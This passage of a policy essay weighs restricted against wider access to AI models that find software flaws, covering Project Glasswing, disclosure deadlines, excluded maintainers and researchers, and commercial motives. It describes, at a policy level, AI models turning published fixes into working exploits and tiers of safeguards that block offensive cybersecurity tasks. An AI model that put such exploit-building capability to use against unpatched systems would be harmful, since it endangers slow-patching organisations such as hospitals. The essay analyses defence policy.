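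However, it could end as early as day 60, because an attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to find the flaw. The experiment with Firefox's published fixes showed that an open-weight model can already turn some fixes into working attacks. On day 61 almost no hospital has installed the fix, so a quick attacker could attack nearly all of them.

If the maintainers needed 120 days instead of 30, the fix would arrive on day 150, and no hospital would have it when the open-weight model appeared. Anthropic's current policy sets a 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw, which would fall on day 120. Unless Anthropic extended the deadline, attackers could read about the flaw a month before the fix arrived.

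From January 2027, the deadline for serious flaws will shrink to 30 days, with a possible 14-day extension, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A short deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, but a company with a paid security team can meet it much more easily than two volunteers with other jobs.

Other companies can protect users who haven't yet installed a fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post from October describes a two-month effort to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. The security firm Wiz had found the same flaws independently, so the coalition was right not to assume that only it knew about them. This kind of effort could protect the hospitals months earlier, but it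 takes many skilled people, and nobody could organise one for every flaw.

### Who had to wait

The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large organisations. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access then, or at most one in 1,000 of those who might need it.

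**Small firms** had no obvious way to get access. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's free credits ran out, which could also make large scans expensive. Since August, some small firms have been able to benefit through products they already buy. Anthropic is building Mythos into security companies' tools, and OpenAI has a similar programme with dozens of vendors. As with Anthropic's code scanner, the customer can't instruct the model directly.

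**Volunteer maintainers** received reports from a model that many of them couldn't use. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access and gave $4 million to open-source security bodies at launch, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. In August it added a $35 million fund, but that also consists of credits, which can pay for a model to draft a fix but not for a volunteer's time to read it.

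**Independent researchers** had to wait until October for Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest Mythos tier. The Hacker News reported that safeguards at this tier blocked 46 of 50 tasks in a cybersecurity test of Claude Opus 5.5, while those at the next tier, which is only for organisations, blocked none. Some of those tasks were probably too dangerous for a lone researcher to perform, but researchers may still need to show how an attack would work to prove that a flaw is serious.

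**European authorities** were largely absent from the early discussions about Mythos, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS that relied on Politico's reporting. It was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. In June, OpenAI announced partnerships with France, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The agency had also reportedly joined Glasswing. But that month's US directive on foreign nationals showed that access from a developer is of limited use to a European agency if another government can suspend it.

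### Does exclusion leave the weakest targets exposed?

A small water company rarely writes its own software, so it may not need a Mythos model to benefit from one. If Microsoft uses one to fix a flaw in Windows, every organisation that installs the update is safer. This is the best argument for starting with large suppliers, and it means the number of excluded organisations overstates how many lost out.

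The argument doesn't hold for organisations that are slow to install updates. When a supplier releases several times as many fixes as usual, a company with one IT worker falls further behind, and each fix may help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Early access for big suppliers could therefore leave the slowest customers worse off for a while. These customers need help installing fixes more than another tool for finding flaws.

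Maintainers and small companies that write their own code lose more from exclusion. Others may not check their code, and attackers can choose the easiest target. Excluding them probably raises the harm they face, compared with a programme that admits more honest defenders at little extra risk. Products that return only a list of fixes come close to offering this kind of access.

Open release would not necessarily have been better, because attackers would probably have learned to use the model before the water company did. My best guess is that restriction helped most weak targets in its first few months, and that developers could have helped them more by spending earlier on repair and installation.

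### Sales and power

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding details while almost none of the flaws had a fix. Scarcity is good publicity, and approved customers become familiar with a product they may later pay for.

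Selective access also gives developers influence over other companies. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with early access can find flaws and improve its products before its rivals do. If Anthropic chooses poorly, a good start-up could lose customers to a worse competitor that was given access. OpenAI has argued that defensive abilities shouldn't be "concentrated in the hands of a few", although it profits from admitting more customers than Anthropic does.

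Anthropic responds to the charge of secrecy by arguing that publishing unfixed flaws would put users at risk. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once the details are published, outsiders can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic didn't invent the flaw afterwards, but it can't show that the flaw was important.

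CMS offers some independent support. It accepts that sceptics may see a publicity stunt, but considers it "naïve and dangerous" to dismiss the warnings. It notes that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the AI Security Institute's practice attack, compared with 16 for the next best model. These results make Schneier's claim about the model hard to accept for April, though GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks.

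Early access can serve a commercial motive and still improve safety. The objection to that motive is strongest as an argument for letting someone else choose the members. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work, but it still makes most of the choices itself.

### A small circle or wider tiers?

The published results don't show whether Anthropic's small group or OpenAI's wider tiers did more for defenders. Anthropic's 129,000 flaws are verified discoveries from a partial survey, while OpenAI's 70,000 are repairs that people recorded in a widely available product. Even two counts of repairs might not be comparable, because one company could fix ten trivial flaws in the time another takes to fix one serious flaw.

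Open source allows a slightly better comparison. In June, OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme had engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits working full-time on 19 projects. They reviewed every flaw before reporting it, helped to write the fixes, and got dozens of them accepted within weeks. That is an average of at least one per project, while Anthropic's 629 fixes across 680 projects took months. OpenAI's projects had agreed to take part, which probably made them quicker to respond, and Anthropic's effort produced many more fixes in total. Even so, the difference seems to come mainly from the engineers, and Anthropic could hire them without giving anyone else access to Mythos.

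Limiting access to a small group makes the most sense in the first weeks, when a few suppliers can fix software that millions of people use and no rival model is available. The case for wider access grows as comparable models appear, because excluding honest defenders then does less to slow attackers. Anthropic moved toward wider access in October, about two months after GLM-5.3 had given attackers a comparable tool for building exploits. Independent researchers and small software companies probably needed access as soon as attackers had that tool.
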